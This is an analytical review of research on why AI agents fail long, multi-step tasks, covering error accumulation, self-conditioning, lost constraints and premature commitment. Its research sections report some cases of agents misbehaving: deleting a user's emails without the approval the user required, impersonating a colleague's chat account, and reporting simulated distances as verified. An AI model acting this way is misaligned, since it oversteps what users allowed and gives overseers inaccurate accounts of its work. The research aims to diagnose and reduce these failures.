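Among the shortest tasks, the average hazard is about 37% per hour. By eight hours, the agent almost never completes a hard task, so nearly all its successes are on easy ones and the average hazard is below 5% per hour. Fitting a single curve to the results would show a steeply falling hazard, even though each task's hazard is constant. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

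Several other results suggest that tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* applies a method from educational testing that gives each task its own difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for the models as a typical task 4.7 times as long. Barry replied that some of this spread probably comes from errors in estimating how long the tasks take humans, which the analysis counts as differences in difficulty. His own model of the data showed less spread.

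Ududec's analysis suggests the same thing. After he allowed for differences between AI models and for a hazard that changes with task length, results within some groups of tasks still rose and fell together in ways his statistical model couldn't explain.

Barry compared two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on the six public tasks where Opus 4.5 had a success rate below 100%. Success rose from 0% to 100% on one task, which involves training a small chatbot, and from 0% to 83% on another. Under a constant hazard, moving from 10% to 90% on a task would require cutting the hazard about 22-fold, yet the 50% horizon only a little more than doubled between the two models. This looks more like Opus 4.6 having learned to do particular things that Opus 4.5 couldn't. But six tasks are very few, and four of them came from one set of research problems that seem to suit Opus 4.6.

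The kind of task can also produce an apparent effect of length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task of two to four hours in the original suite, and *How to game the METR plot* suggests a reason. There were only six such tasks, and most were cybersecurity contests, a field in which AI companies were cautious about training their models. Length may not matter at all in some settings. METR's note says that OpenAI found no correlation between pay and model success on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, though pay should roughly reflect the hours involved. The note's author doesn't know why there was no correlation.

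If agents fail long tasks mainly because those tasks are more likely to contain something they can't do, there is less reason to think that staying reliable is a separate capability. Barry's comparison of curves for how success declines with task length gives some further support to the hypothesis that there is one capability and tasks vary in difficulty. A log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks, and estimating a separate slope for each model added only noise. If reliability varied independently of ability, some models should have had noticeably steeper curves than others with the same 50% horizon. But the suite may be too small to reveal modest differences, and it contains mostly technical tasks that a program can mark.

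Consistent failure doesn't rule out accumulated errors either. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts, so it would seem to fail every time. Two tasks that each take a person two hours might require very different numbers of steps from an agent. METR's results are evidence against a single per-minute failure rate across all tasks, but errors could still compound within each task.

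### Five explanations for failure on long tasks

Accumulated slips are one of at least five possible reasons why longer tasks are harder for agents. Another is that long tasks are less well defined. Writing a ten-line function takes little judgement, while a day's programming involves many design choices with no clearly right answer. Long tasks may also need more specialised knowledge. METR excludes tasks that split easily into short ones, so the long tasks that remain may be ones that require expertise in a field such as cryptography. But models seem to know the relevant fields well, so missing knowledge is probably a minor cause of failure in METR's suite.

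Long runs may also put models in situations they rarely saw in training, since developers probably train them mostly on shorter tasks. A model may make more errors once its context contains its own earlier ones, an effect called self-conditioning. Finally, long tasks require agents to manage time and resources. An agent with eight hours to improve a machine-learning system has to decide which experiments to run with limited computing power. Models often misjudge how long their work will take, and may persist with an approach that isn't working.

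Poor judgement, missing knowledge or bad time management would explain the tasks that GPT-5 always failed better than random slips would. Random slips would more naturally explain the tasks it only sometimes failed. Self-conditioning predicts that the hazard rises during a run. The falling hazard seems to contradict this, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks could hide a rise within each task.

Small errors accumulating at the same rate per minute in every field also can't explain the differences between fields. METR's note reports similar time horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive images poorly. A different error rate for each field could explain this gap.

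Of the five explanations, poor judgement and missing knowledge are weak grounds for a second capability, because they would hamper an agent on novel problems too. Self-conditioning and poor time management are stronger grounds, because they could ruin a long task even if the agent could do every part of it separately. METR's success rates can't show how much either contributes, because the tasks that take people longest also tend to be the hardest, as Hamilton observes. Separating length from difficulty requires a test in which every step is equally easy and only the number of steps changes.

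## Can a model that knows what to do still fail to carry it out?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., September 2025) distinguishes planning from execution, which means carrying out steps already decided. Its test gives the model the whole plan and all the knowledge it needs, so only execution can go wrong. Every step is easy, and only the number of steps changes.

### Keeping a running total

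The model starts with a dictionary of a hundred common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. This takes no insight, however many turns there are. If the first two words are "doubt" (−64) and "alone" (46), the correct answers are −64 and −18.

The researchers first ran seven fairly small models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would get through 15 turns without a mistake 86% of the time. To do as badly as Qwen3-32B, a model has to average less than about 95.5% per turn.

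Larger models lasted for more turns, which is a little surprising because people usually credit them with knowing more or planning better, and this task requires neither. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may contain redundant circuits that cancel out one another's errors. But taking a majority vote over many answers from a smaller model gave only a small improvement.

Models stayed almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. They seem to have struggled to keep track of a changing total while doing something else. Similarly, an agent that can read an invoice and add up a column might still lose track of the balance halfway through a stack of invoices.

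### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The models also became less accurate as a run went on, which a constant error rate can't explain. A long history might lower accuracy whatever it contains, or a model's earlier mistakes might make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues separated these effects by replacing the model's past answers with artificial ones and choosing what fraction would be wrong. If accuracy at turn 100 is low even after a history with no errors, the cause is the length of the context, and any further drop when a history of the same length contains more errors is caused by the errors.

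Both effects appeared, with accuracy at turn 100 below its starting level even when the history was flawless, and falling further as the researchers added errors. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even when that total was wrong, so carrying over a wrong total did not in itself lower accuracy. The researchers explain this self-conditioning by noting that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a wrong sum is more likely after many other wrong sums.

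Making models larger helped with only one of the two effects. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. This is the experiment's best evidence that reliability is a partly separate capability, because a developer could make a model larger and better at most things without fixing this weakness.

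It is harder to say how often self-conditioning causes failures in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of those on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They admit that these judgements are subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it still misunderstands the task, not because the mistake is in its context. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, which varies the number of steps from 5 to 50 in three kinds of puzzle, treats a constant error rate per step as a useful approximation, so error rates may not rise noticeably in every long task.

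### Thinking before answering

All of these models answered without reasoning first. A "thinking" model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and developers train it to do this well with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

Thinking also increased how much a model could do in one go. In another test, the researchers supplied many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without any written reasoning, not even the largest models managed more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, managed over a hundred. The leading models of 2025 differed widely:

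| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% success (September 2025) | Implied errors, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in about 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in about 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in about 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in about 540 |

Adding a list of numbers may not be a true test of sequential work, because a model could in principle add them in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with multiplication of small matrices, which is harder to do in parallel, and found a similar pattern. Models that answered immediately couldn't multiply even two matrices, and thinking first helped a great deal.

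Developers also use this kind of reasoning to make models better at hard problems. If one change improves performance on both hard problems and long, tedious sums, the two probably depend on something in common. Failing to keep a running total is therefore distinct from failing to solve a hard problem, but the shared remedy is evidence against a clean separation between the two capabilities.

Thinking may have worked here because the models ignored their old answers and so escaped the influence of their old mistakes. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the harness deleted the reasoning from previous turns. This makes the result weaker evidence about multi-day work, because an agent on the third day of an audit has to build on what it concluded on the first two days.

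Other remedies had similar limits. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop self-conditioning, although the test required fabricating the earlier reasoning, which makes the result less certain. Telling models to recheck every total helped the Gemma models at first but filled their context windows sooner. It hardly improved the thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked well, but only because the latest total contains everything the model needs. In office work, the same fix would delete earlier instructions that still apply, such as one from Monday not to email a client.

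### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A few months earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple had reported similar failures and drawn a broader conclusion. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they tested thinking models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made longer. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution while the method stays the same.

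In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but began to fail at around eight, which take 255. With enough disks, the accuracy of every model tested fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models failed at about the same point as before. If the models' trouble had been finding the method, this should have helped. Shojaee and colleagues said that the models had trouble carrying out steps as well as finding solutions, but many critics of AI took the paper as proof that the models couldn't reason at all. Sinha and colleagues argue that these were failures of execution, since the models followed a correct plan for many moves before making a mistake. With ten disks,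 the first mistake typically came around move 100 of 1,023.

Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which pointed out that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, yet the test marked models as failing when they didn't find a solution. On the Tower of Hanoi, some models had stopped on purpose, stating that this was to keep the answer short. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They did this with very high accuracy in the few trials he ran.

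Limits on answer length can't be the whole explanation. By Lawsen's own estimate, the models had room to write out the moves for 12 or 13 disks, but most failed before nine. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, continuing from wherever it had got to. It still started having trouble at around eight disks.

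The same model did much better on solvable versions of River Crossing. It reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, which took up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with only four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of crossings work.

The original experiment therefore mixed two kinds of failure. The Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied mainly tests execution, while a tight River Crossing puzzle tests finding a solution. The comparison also shows that a model need not fail just because a solution is long. With a boat that holds four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across. The Tower of Hanoi is harder to carry out because the player has to track an arrangement that changes with every move.

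### Wouldn't an agent just write a program?

Lawsen's result suggests an objection to all of these tests. Nobody would ask an employee to write out 32,767 moves by hand or add 2,000 numbers in their head. An agent with a computer would write a few lines of code to do these tasks, so its failures without one may be weak evidence of how reliable it is at work.

The objection seems right for these particular tasks, because an agent that does all its sums in code doesn't need to be good at doing them itself. Sinha and colleagues call improvement on their task necessary, though not sufficient, for long real-world work, but it doesn't seem necessary for an agent like that.

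The objection still leaves a gap between knowing a method and carrying it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the models that could write a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, but it had failed to write out the moves for far fewer disks. It clearly had the method and couldn't follow it by hand. This doesn't show that a model can solve novel problems while failing at routine ones, because the program is a standard textbook exercise and writing it may take only memory.

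Code also helps only with the parts of a job that somebody can state as exact rules. Sinha and colleagues reply that much reasoning is too fuzzy for this, and that calling the right tools at the right time is itself a matter of execution. An agent deciding which of 400 customer complaints deserve a refund can use a program to open the emails and count the refunds, but it has to judge each complaint itself and apply the same standard to the 390th as to the tenth. A model whose earlier mistakes make later ones more likely could do this badly even with perfect tools. The running-total experiment makes that plausible, but it didn't test judgements of this kind.

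### A single step that dominates

If earlier steps can mislead a model, one remedy is to hide them. In *LEAD* (March 2026), Pushkin and Abbé tested the limits of this remedy and reported results for four thinking models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both set to low reasoning effort. They gave the models the winning strategy and allowed no tools.

One experiment compared two ways of hiding earlier moves from the model. In the first, the model made as many moves as it could in one reply, then started afresh from the position it had reached. In the second, it made each move in a separate call and saw only the current position. Both methods keep the context short, but isolating every move generally worked better. A model that makes several moves in one reply still accumulates earlier steps in its context, so shortening the context between replies doesn't fully protect it. GPT-5.2 was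 a partial exception, and did better with restarts on the larger puzzles.

When steps are isolated, no later step can reveal or repair an earlier mistake. This mattered little on the Tower of Hanoi. With up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate on any single move was at most 8%, and a vote among repeated attempts can remove scattered errors like these.

In Checkers Jumping, a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones have to swap places, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n checkers of each colour. The errors clustered on a few moves, and with 12 or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini got some of these wrong more than half the time. In these errors, the model usually chose the right move but left out a checker when it copied a long run of identical red ones.

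One such step can cause more failures than all the others combined. If a model gets each of 194 moves in a 195-move puzzle right 99.99% of the time and the remaining move right 30% of the time, it will solve the puzzle in about 29% of attempts. Making the other 194 moves perfect would raise this to only 30%. Voting would lower the success rate if the model gives the same wrong answer whenever it misses the hard move, because that answer would nearly always win the vote. With isolated moves and voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour, 16% with 12 and none with 13.

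Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, restores a little context where the model seems unsure. If repeated attempts at a move give different answers, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it. It then accepts the first move to lead the vote by three. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers from zero to 76%, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers, which take 323 moves. The method also took a lot of computation, with o4-mini using about seven million tokens (chunks of text) for a 13-checker solution, or roughly 36,000 per move.

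Looking ahead works because a move may be hard only when the model starts from certain positions. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move in the 15-checker puzzle right half the time when it started at that move, but every time when it started two moves earlier. After a correct first move, it tended to continue correctly, which is the helpful counterpart of self-conditioning.

These results fit METR's finding that agents always fail some tasks and always complete others. A model that repeatedly miscopies the same row has a gap in its skill, and a few such gaps can make it look generally unreliable. The gaps also differed between models, so the puzzle can't be the only source of the difficulty.

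Planning and execution can also be hard to separate. On the Tower of Hanoi, most of o4-mini's errors were wrong choices of move, even though the prompt contained the strategy. Applying a general rule to a particular position takes some reasoning, so following a plan may never be pure execution.

Some people think a decline with length is unavoidable. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, gives a proof that a model's advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially as an unbroken line of reasoning gets longer. But the proof assumes that every step destroys a fixed share of the information that distinguishes right from wrong, which is most of what it is meant to prove. Sinha and colleagues describe their results more cautiously, as observations about current models that further training might change.

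### Steps that depend on one another

Keeping a running total requires only one earlier number. *LongCoT* (2026) tests something closer to a real project, in which later steps draw on several earlier ones. It contains 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short question and a checkable answer, but reaching that answer can take tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Leading models can do each step separately, but when the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 solved only 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%.

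*LongCoT* attributes these failures to weakness at reasoning over long stretches. That is reasonable, but the failures don't show that the models lack a separate capability. A model that gets 99% of its steps right would solve a problem with 230 dependent steps only about 10% of the time, so ordinary slips could produce scores as low as these. The models also had to work out the order of the steps themselves, so *LongCoT* tests planning as well as execution.

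Both scores date from the benchmark's release, so newer models may do better.

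## Do agents keep constraints in mind and revise early assumptions?

The puzzles and running totals gave models one rule to follow and no assumptions to revise. An agent doing several days of office work also has to respect constraints set earlier and drop its own assumptions when later evidence contradicts them. It could fail by emailing a client on Wednesday after being told on Monday not to, or by still treating sales figures as including tax after seeing evidence that they don't. Researchers have mostly studied these two skills separately, and the case for a distinct capability is stronger for respecting constraints than for revising assumptions.

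### Constraints on everyday errands

Koc and colleagues built ShellBench from more than ten million requests that people had made to AI assistants. They grouped similar requests, and developers turned common kinds into 100 tasks. A typical task starts with a workspace of 188 files, such as emails, calendars, receipts and chat logs, some of them out of date. For 90 of the tasks, an attempt passes only if it meets every requirement on a list, usually of seven or eight. Just over half of the requirements are "safety" requirements, which cover any harmful or prohibited step, from leaking a bank token to booking an appointment over a family commitment. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, marks the attempts.

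The most widely repeated result, as reported in UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, is that agents failed to take into account the need to pick up a child in 79.5% of cases. That figure comes from one requirement on one task, where the plan had to cover a school pick-up between 3:45 and 4:10 p.m. and include a backup. Of 531 attempts, pooled across strong and weak models, 422 failed this requirement. It was by far the most frequently failed safety requirement in the 20 tasks chosen for public release. Answers that didn't mention the pick-up at all also failed, so the figure partly measures how complete the answers were.

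A second task suggests that the school run is less typical than it looked. The agent had to reply to a clinic without offering any appointment that clashed with work commitments or a family drop-off or pick-up, and only 16.2% of attempts failed. Agents evidently can respect a family's timetable when the task is to choose a time, but they seem to do much worse when the timetable only limits a task about something else.

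Across the whole benchmark, agents met individual safety requirements 94% of the time. At that rate, an agent facing eight independent requirements would meet all eight only 61% of the time, so ordinary slips could produce many of the failures. Some failures may also be marking errors. When people re-marked a sample of the safety decisions, they confirmed 81 of the 84 passes but only 10 of the 17 failures.

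Comparing models gives better evidence for a separate capability. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came fourth, with a pass rate of 58.7% against 62.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But among attempts that got everything else right, Gemini broke a safety requirement 13.8% of the time and Astra 6.5%. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed only 35.4% of its attempts overall, yet its rate of 6.8% was close to Astra's. So how reliably a model follows constraints doesn't depend only on its general competence. The Kimi comparison is weaker evidence, because a weak model's correct attempts may come from easier tasks with fewer traps. This matters less for Gemini and Astra, which are closer in overall ability.

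The harness made little difference on average. Mean pass rates ranged from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw, compared with 18.8% to 62.5% across models. But the harness mattered more for some models. Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 56% of attempts in the Pi harness and 38% in Claude Code, where it left no files in almost a fifth of its runs. Even GPT-6 Astra's consistency varied by harness. It succeeded in all three identical runs 48.8% of the time on average, ranging from 37.7% in Claude Code to 54.7% in Codex. But when Koc and colleagues excluded runs that left no files, safety failure rates across the five harnesses were all between 14.3% and 14.7%.

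ShellBench can't show that the model, rather than the harness, is at fault when an agent forgets a constraint during multi-day work. The median run took between 1.3 and 2.9 minutes, depending on the harness, so the harnesses probably had little need to discard anything. An agent that overlooks the school run within two minutes has failed to find the constraint or to see that it matters, rather than forgotten it.

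### How a summary loses a rule

Over several days, an agent may forget things because the harness has to shorten its history. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes the usual method, context compaction. When the history exceeds a set length, the harness has a language model summarise the whole history. The summary then replaces the history, and the agent sees only the summary and whatever comes after it.

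A rule can easily be lost when an agent summarizes its work. If the agent is halfway through a report, the summary will cover the report but may omit an instruction never to email a certain client, because no email has come up. The agent can reopen a file to check what the code does, but it can't recover a remark that existed only in the conversation. The risk also grows with each summary. If each one had a 90% chance of keeping a given rule, the rule would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten, because later summaries couldn't restore what an earlier one had dropped.

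*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that forcing models with very large context windows to summarise their context much earlier than they needed to barely changed their scores on agent benchmarks. But the more times a model summarised, the more often its summaries dropped rules. In records of real programming sessions, the summaries lost instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Benchmarks seldom include many such instructions, so a system can score well while becoming worse at following them in real use.

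*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) shows that an agent can lose a user's constraint when its context is compacted into a summary. A user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and adds, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent complies until compaction, when the summary leaves out that condition and describes the job as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user then asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval.

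This example gives no evidence that the agent had become worse at following instructions, because it carried out the only instruction it still had. The proposed remedy is a separate program that picks out the user's standing constraints and stores them apart from the summary. If this works, it supports the hypothesis that agents have one capability and fail where the harness loses information. But a language model usually writes the summary, so the harness isn't the only cause. Leaving out the rule about the client is an error of judgement about what will matter later, and a more capable model might not make it.

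### Guessing too early

Unlike constraints, assumptions often come from the agent itself. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as writing a program into pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece per turn. Models scored an average of 39% lower than when they received everything at once, although they had the same information by the end.

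They repeated each conversation many times and split the loss into a drop in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude was a model's 90th-percentile score, and unreliability was the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell only modestly, but unreliability roughly doubled. For example, a model whose runs had scored between 75 and 95 might now score between 40 and 80. The models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too soon and then kept relying on that answer when the real details arrived.

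The split is good evidence that a model can be capable of a task and still do it unreliably. It is less clear that reliability is a separate ability. The better runs show that models can sometimes avoid or undo a bad guess, and people also do a job less well when they receive it in fragments. The conversations were also short, and the model could have asked for the missing details, so the result may reflect a tendency to answer too early as much as an inability to change course.

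### Evidence that nobody acts on

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same habit in longer runs. Its first example is an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It had seen evidence that its message hadn't gone to Alex, but never used that evidence.

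They then examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. In 68 of them (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the agents' mistake before the failure became visible. The agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of those runs. In 41, an agent had received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the problem but carried on. For example, one agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

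Noticing a problem didn't help much either. In 34 runs the agents responded to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the mistaken belief or the work based on it, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem returned in another form.

These figures can't show how rarely agents revise their beliefs, because the study includes only failures. Suppose that agents notice and fix nine in ten of their mistaken assumptions. Most of the runs in which they did so would succeed and be left out of the sample, while the runs in which they didn't would look just like those that Wang, Wen and colleagues describe. To estimate how often agents revise their beliefs, researchers would have to examine successful runs too.

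The study has other weaknesses. Its sample consists of 20 pilot runs chosen to cover a range of lengths, plus the first batches the researchers completed, drawn from two public collections released by other teams in 2025. The researchers left out seven records that were too long to read in one pass, even though the study is about long tasks. Claude, an AI model, labelled the runs, and nobody measured how often people would agree with its labels. In 59% of the runs that already had a human label, Claude placed the start of the trouble within one step of it, though the two labels answer slightly different questions. In more than half of the 29 runs from one system, the harness produced the final answer itself after a content filter had blocked the lead agent.

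### Can anyone see an agent settle?

If agents settle on an interpretation too early, it would be useful to catch them at it. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tried to do this by looking inside the model. At each step a language model represents what it has read as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. They gave an agent the same question ten times, recorded its hidden state at the fourth step of each run and measured how alike the ten states were:

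similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs

where hᵢ is the hidden state in run i and the cosine is 1 if two states point in exactly the same direction. High similarity means that the runs have arrived at much the same internal state, even though each could have gone its own way.

On 94 questions from a test that requires looking up several facts, greater similarity was associated with less variation in how many steps the runs eventually took (a correlation of −0.35). The same pattern appeared in two other models. A monitor given three partial runs could predict fairly well which questions would produce variable behaviour.

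This can detect that an agent has settled, but not whether it settled too soon, because that depends on whether its answer was right. Levels of hidden-state similarity overlapped between questions that the agent almost always got right and questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. On the harder half of the questions, the association disappeared. Much of it also arose because runs that had retrieved the same documents had similar hidden states and behaved alike. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text that each run had read, hardly any association remained.

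### Recording what depends on what

Another approach is to make early commitments easier to undo. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer of software to an agent that searches the web and writes research reports. The software keeps a graph of the agent's sources, claims, assumptions, plans and drafts, and records which depend on which. Suppose the agent assumes that a company's sales figures include tax, and bases a revenue table and a forecast on that assumption. When a reliable source contradicts the assumption, the software retracts it and marks the table and the forecast as stale. It leaves a section on staff numbers unchanged, because that section didn't depend on the assumption.

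DeepRewind also tries to stop bad commitments before they happen. A language model estimates how far a claim would narrow the competing explanations (κ), how much conflicting information it would suppress (λ) and how costly it would be to undo (γ). The average of the three gives a score for irreversibility. The model also estimates the chance that later research would expose a mistake (TC), and the software accepts the claim only if

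irreversibility × (1 − TC) < 0.35

If κ, λ and γ are all 0.6, a claim with a 50% chance of exposure scores 0.30 and the agent accepts it. A claim with only a 20% chance scores 0.48, and the agent has to keep looking. This seems sensible, because a mistake that is hard to undo does less harm if the agent will probably discover it.

Later evidence invalidated 31.7% of the claims that a GPT-4o agent accepted without DeepRewind, and 13.1% with it. When the agent started from the least plausible of five competing beliefs, the figures rose to 46.4% and 20.2%, which shows how much a bad start can matter. DeepRewind is designed to block claims it rates as risky, so some of the reduction is expected. Report quality is a more independent test, and it improved only slightly. With DeepRewind, agents found on average 3.6 percentage points more of the insights that the benchmarks tested for.

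Replacing the model helped far more than adding DeepRewind. On one of the two benchmarks, GPT-4o found 16.2% of the insights alone and 19.6% with DeepRewind, while GPT-5.4 found 36.5% alone. This suggests that either premature commitment wasn't GPT-4o's main limitation or DeepRewind corrects only a little of it. It doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is better at revising its beliefs, because the two models differ in many other ways.

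After correcting a false belief, an agent may also need to repair the belief's effects. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze agents partway through a task, just after they had saved a wrong value, and let other models take over. The new agents got 51% of the next few items right when given an uninformative note, and 66% when given a truthful note that named the error and gave the correct value. In another version, the history falsely showed the previous agent entering the correct value, although the wrong one was still saved, and the share of correct items fell from 50% to 44%. A summary that leaves out an old mistake could do similar harm, because the agent needs to know about the mistake to repair its effects.

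### A choice that looks best today

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that the problem starts before any evidence arrives, because a model that reasons step by step picks whatever looks best at each step and so commits to a course before considering where it leads.

Take an agent that has two days to prepare a quarterly report. On Monday it can copy last quarter's spreadsheet or rebuild the figures from the ledger. The company has since changed its spending categories, so the old spreadsheet will fit badly on Tuesday. Each step earns a score for how much it advances the report:

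| Monday's choice | Score | Tuesday's choice | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the old spreadsheet | 8 | Patch the categories | 1 | 9 |
| Copy the old spreadsheet | 8 | Leave them alone | 0 | 8 |
| Rebuild from the ledger | 5 | Use the new categories | 9 | 14 |
| Rebuild from the ledger | 5 | Keep the old categories | 4 | 9 |

An agent that compares only Monday's scores copies the spreadsheet, because 8 beats 5, and can then finish with 9 at most. An agent that looks one day ahead rebuilds the figures and finishes with 14. If the 9 in the third row were 1,000, the first agent would fall much further behind but still make the same choice, because it never considers that number. Wang, Wu and colleagues use roughly this argument to prove that such an agent can do arbitrarily badly.

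Keeping more plans open doesn't solve the problem. An agent that kept its two best-looking plans instead of one would keep the ledger plan here. But if there were a third option on Monday with a score of 7, the agent would keep the 8 and the 7 and drop the ledger plan. However many plans an agent keeps, it can still drop the best one if enough others look better at first. The proposed remedy, FLARE, simulates where each action leads, uses the results to score the first step, takes only that step and then plans again.

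In one set of experiments, agents answered questions by following links between facts in a database. Agents that scored options one step at a time usually went wrong within the first few steps and rarely recovered. Forcing every agent to start correctly made their results about equal, and forcing them into a tempting wrong start made them all fail. In this setting, therefore, the first choice caused the later failures.

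The conclusion that reasoning and planning are different capabilities is less secure, because it depends on defining reasoning as choosing the best-looking next step. A thinking model can look ahead by writing "the categories changed, so the old spreadsheet will cause trouble tomorrow" before it acts. The experiments also used a fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by default. And choices in an office are often easier to reverse than those in the proof. An agent that copies the spreadsheet on Monday can go back to the ledger on Tuesday and lose only a day. The mistake usually becomes irreversible because the agent doesn't go back, which is the same failure to revise that the study of failed runs found.

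### Persistence and flexibility

There is a trade-off between keeping constraints and revising assumptions. If a developer trains an agent to give more weight to what it read or decided on the first day, the agent will be more likely to remember the rule about the client, but also more likely to stick to its guess about the sales tax. Training it to give more weight to recent information would help it correct the guess but make it more likely to forget the rule. Similarly, a summary of the history that drops Monday's details may lose a good instruction along with a bad assumption.

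If so, reliability over long tasks may not be one skill. An agent could be excellent at keeping to instructions and poor at revising its assumptions, and a single score for long tasks would hide the difference. Persistence alone also isn't enough to make an agent more accurate. When Mehta and Datta told an agent to commit to a strategy, its behaviour varied 28% less than after a neutral instruction of the same length, but its answers were no more accurate.

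The trade-off isn't inevitable, though. People can avoid it by remembering where each belief came from. Monday's rule came from a manager, so only the manager can withdraw it, while the belief about tax was a guess that one receipt could overturn. The remedy in *Lost in Context Compaction* helps with rules by storing the user's constraints separately, and DeepRewind helps with guesses by recording assumptions as assumptions. An agent that could tell rules from guesses without this help might get better at both keeping rules and dropping guesses. Measuring both habits in the same set of models could test this. If the models that keep rules best are the worst at dropping guesses, there are at least two skills with a trade-off between them. If the same models do well at both, telling rules from guesses may be the skill that matters.

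### Don't novel problems require the same thing?

Solving novel problems can also require changing one's mind in response to evidence. A mathematician who finds a counterexample to a lemma after building on it for a week has to work out which of the later results still hold. The decision tree applies to proofs too, since the most promising first step may lead nowhere. DeepRewind's results come from open-ended research, where agents also accepted claims that later evidence overturned. If models solve open problems by revising their ideas, they already have the capability that long projects supposedly require.

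Agents can also weigh conflicting evidence well when their current decision depends on it. In ShellBench's dinner task, a saved web page listed one restaurant as open, but an email showed that it was closed for a private event. Across all twelve models, 522 of 531 attempts recommended the right restaurant. The agents hadn't already chosen the wrong one, so the task tests judgement more than the ability to revise an earlier decision.

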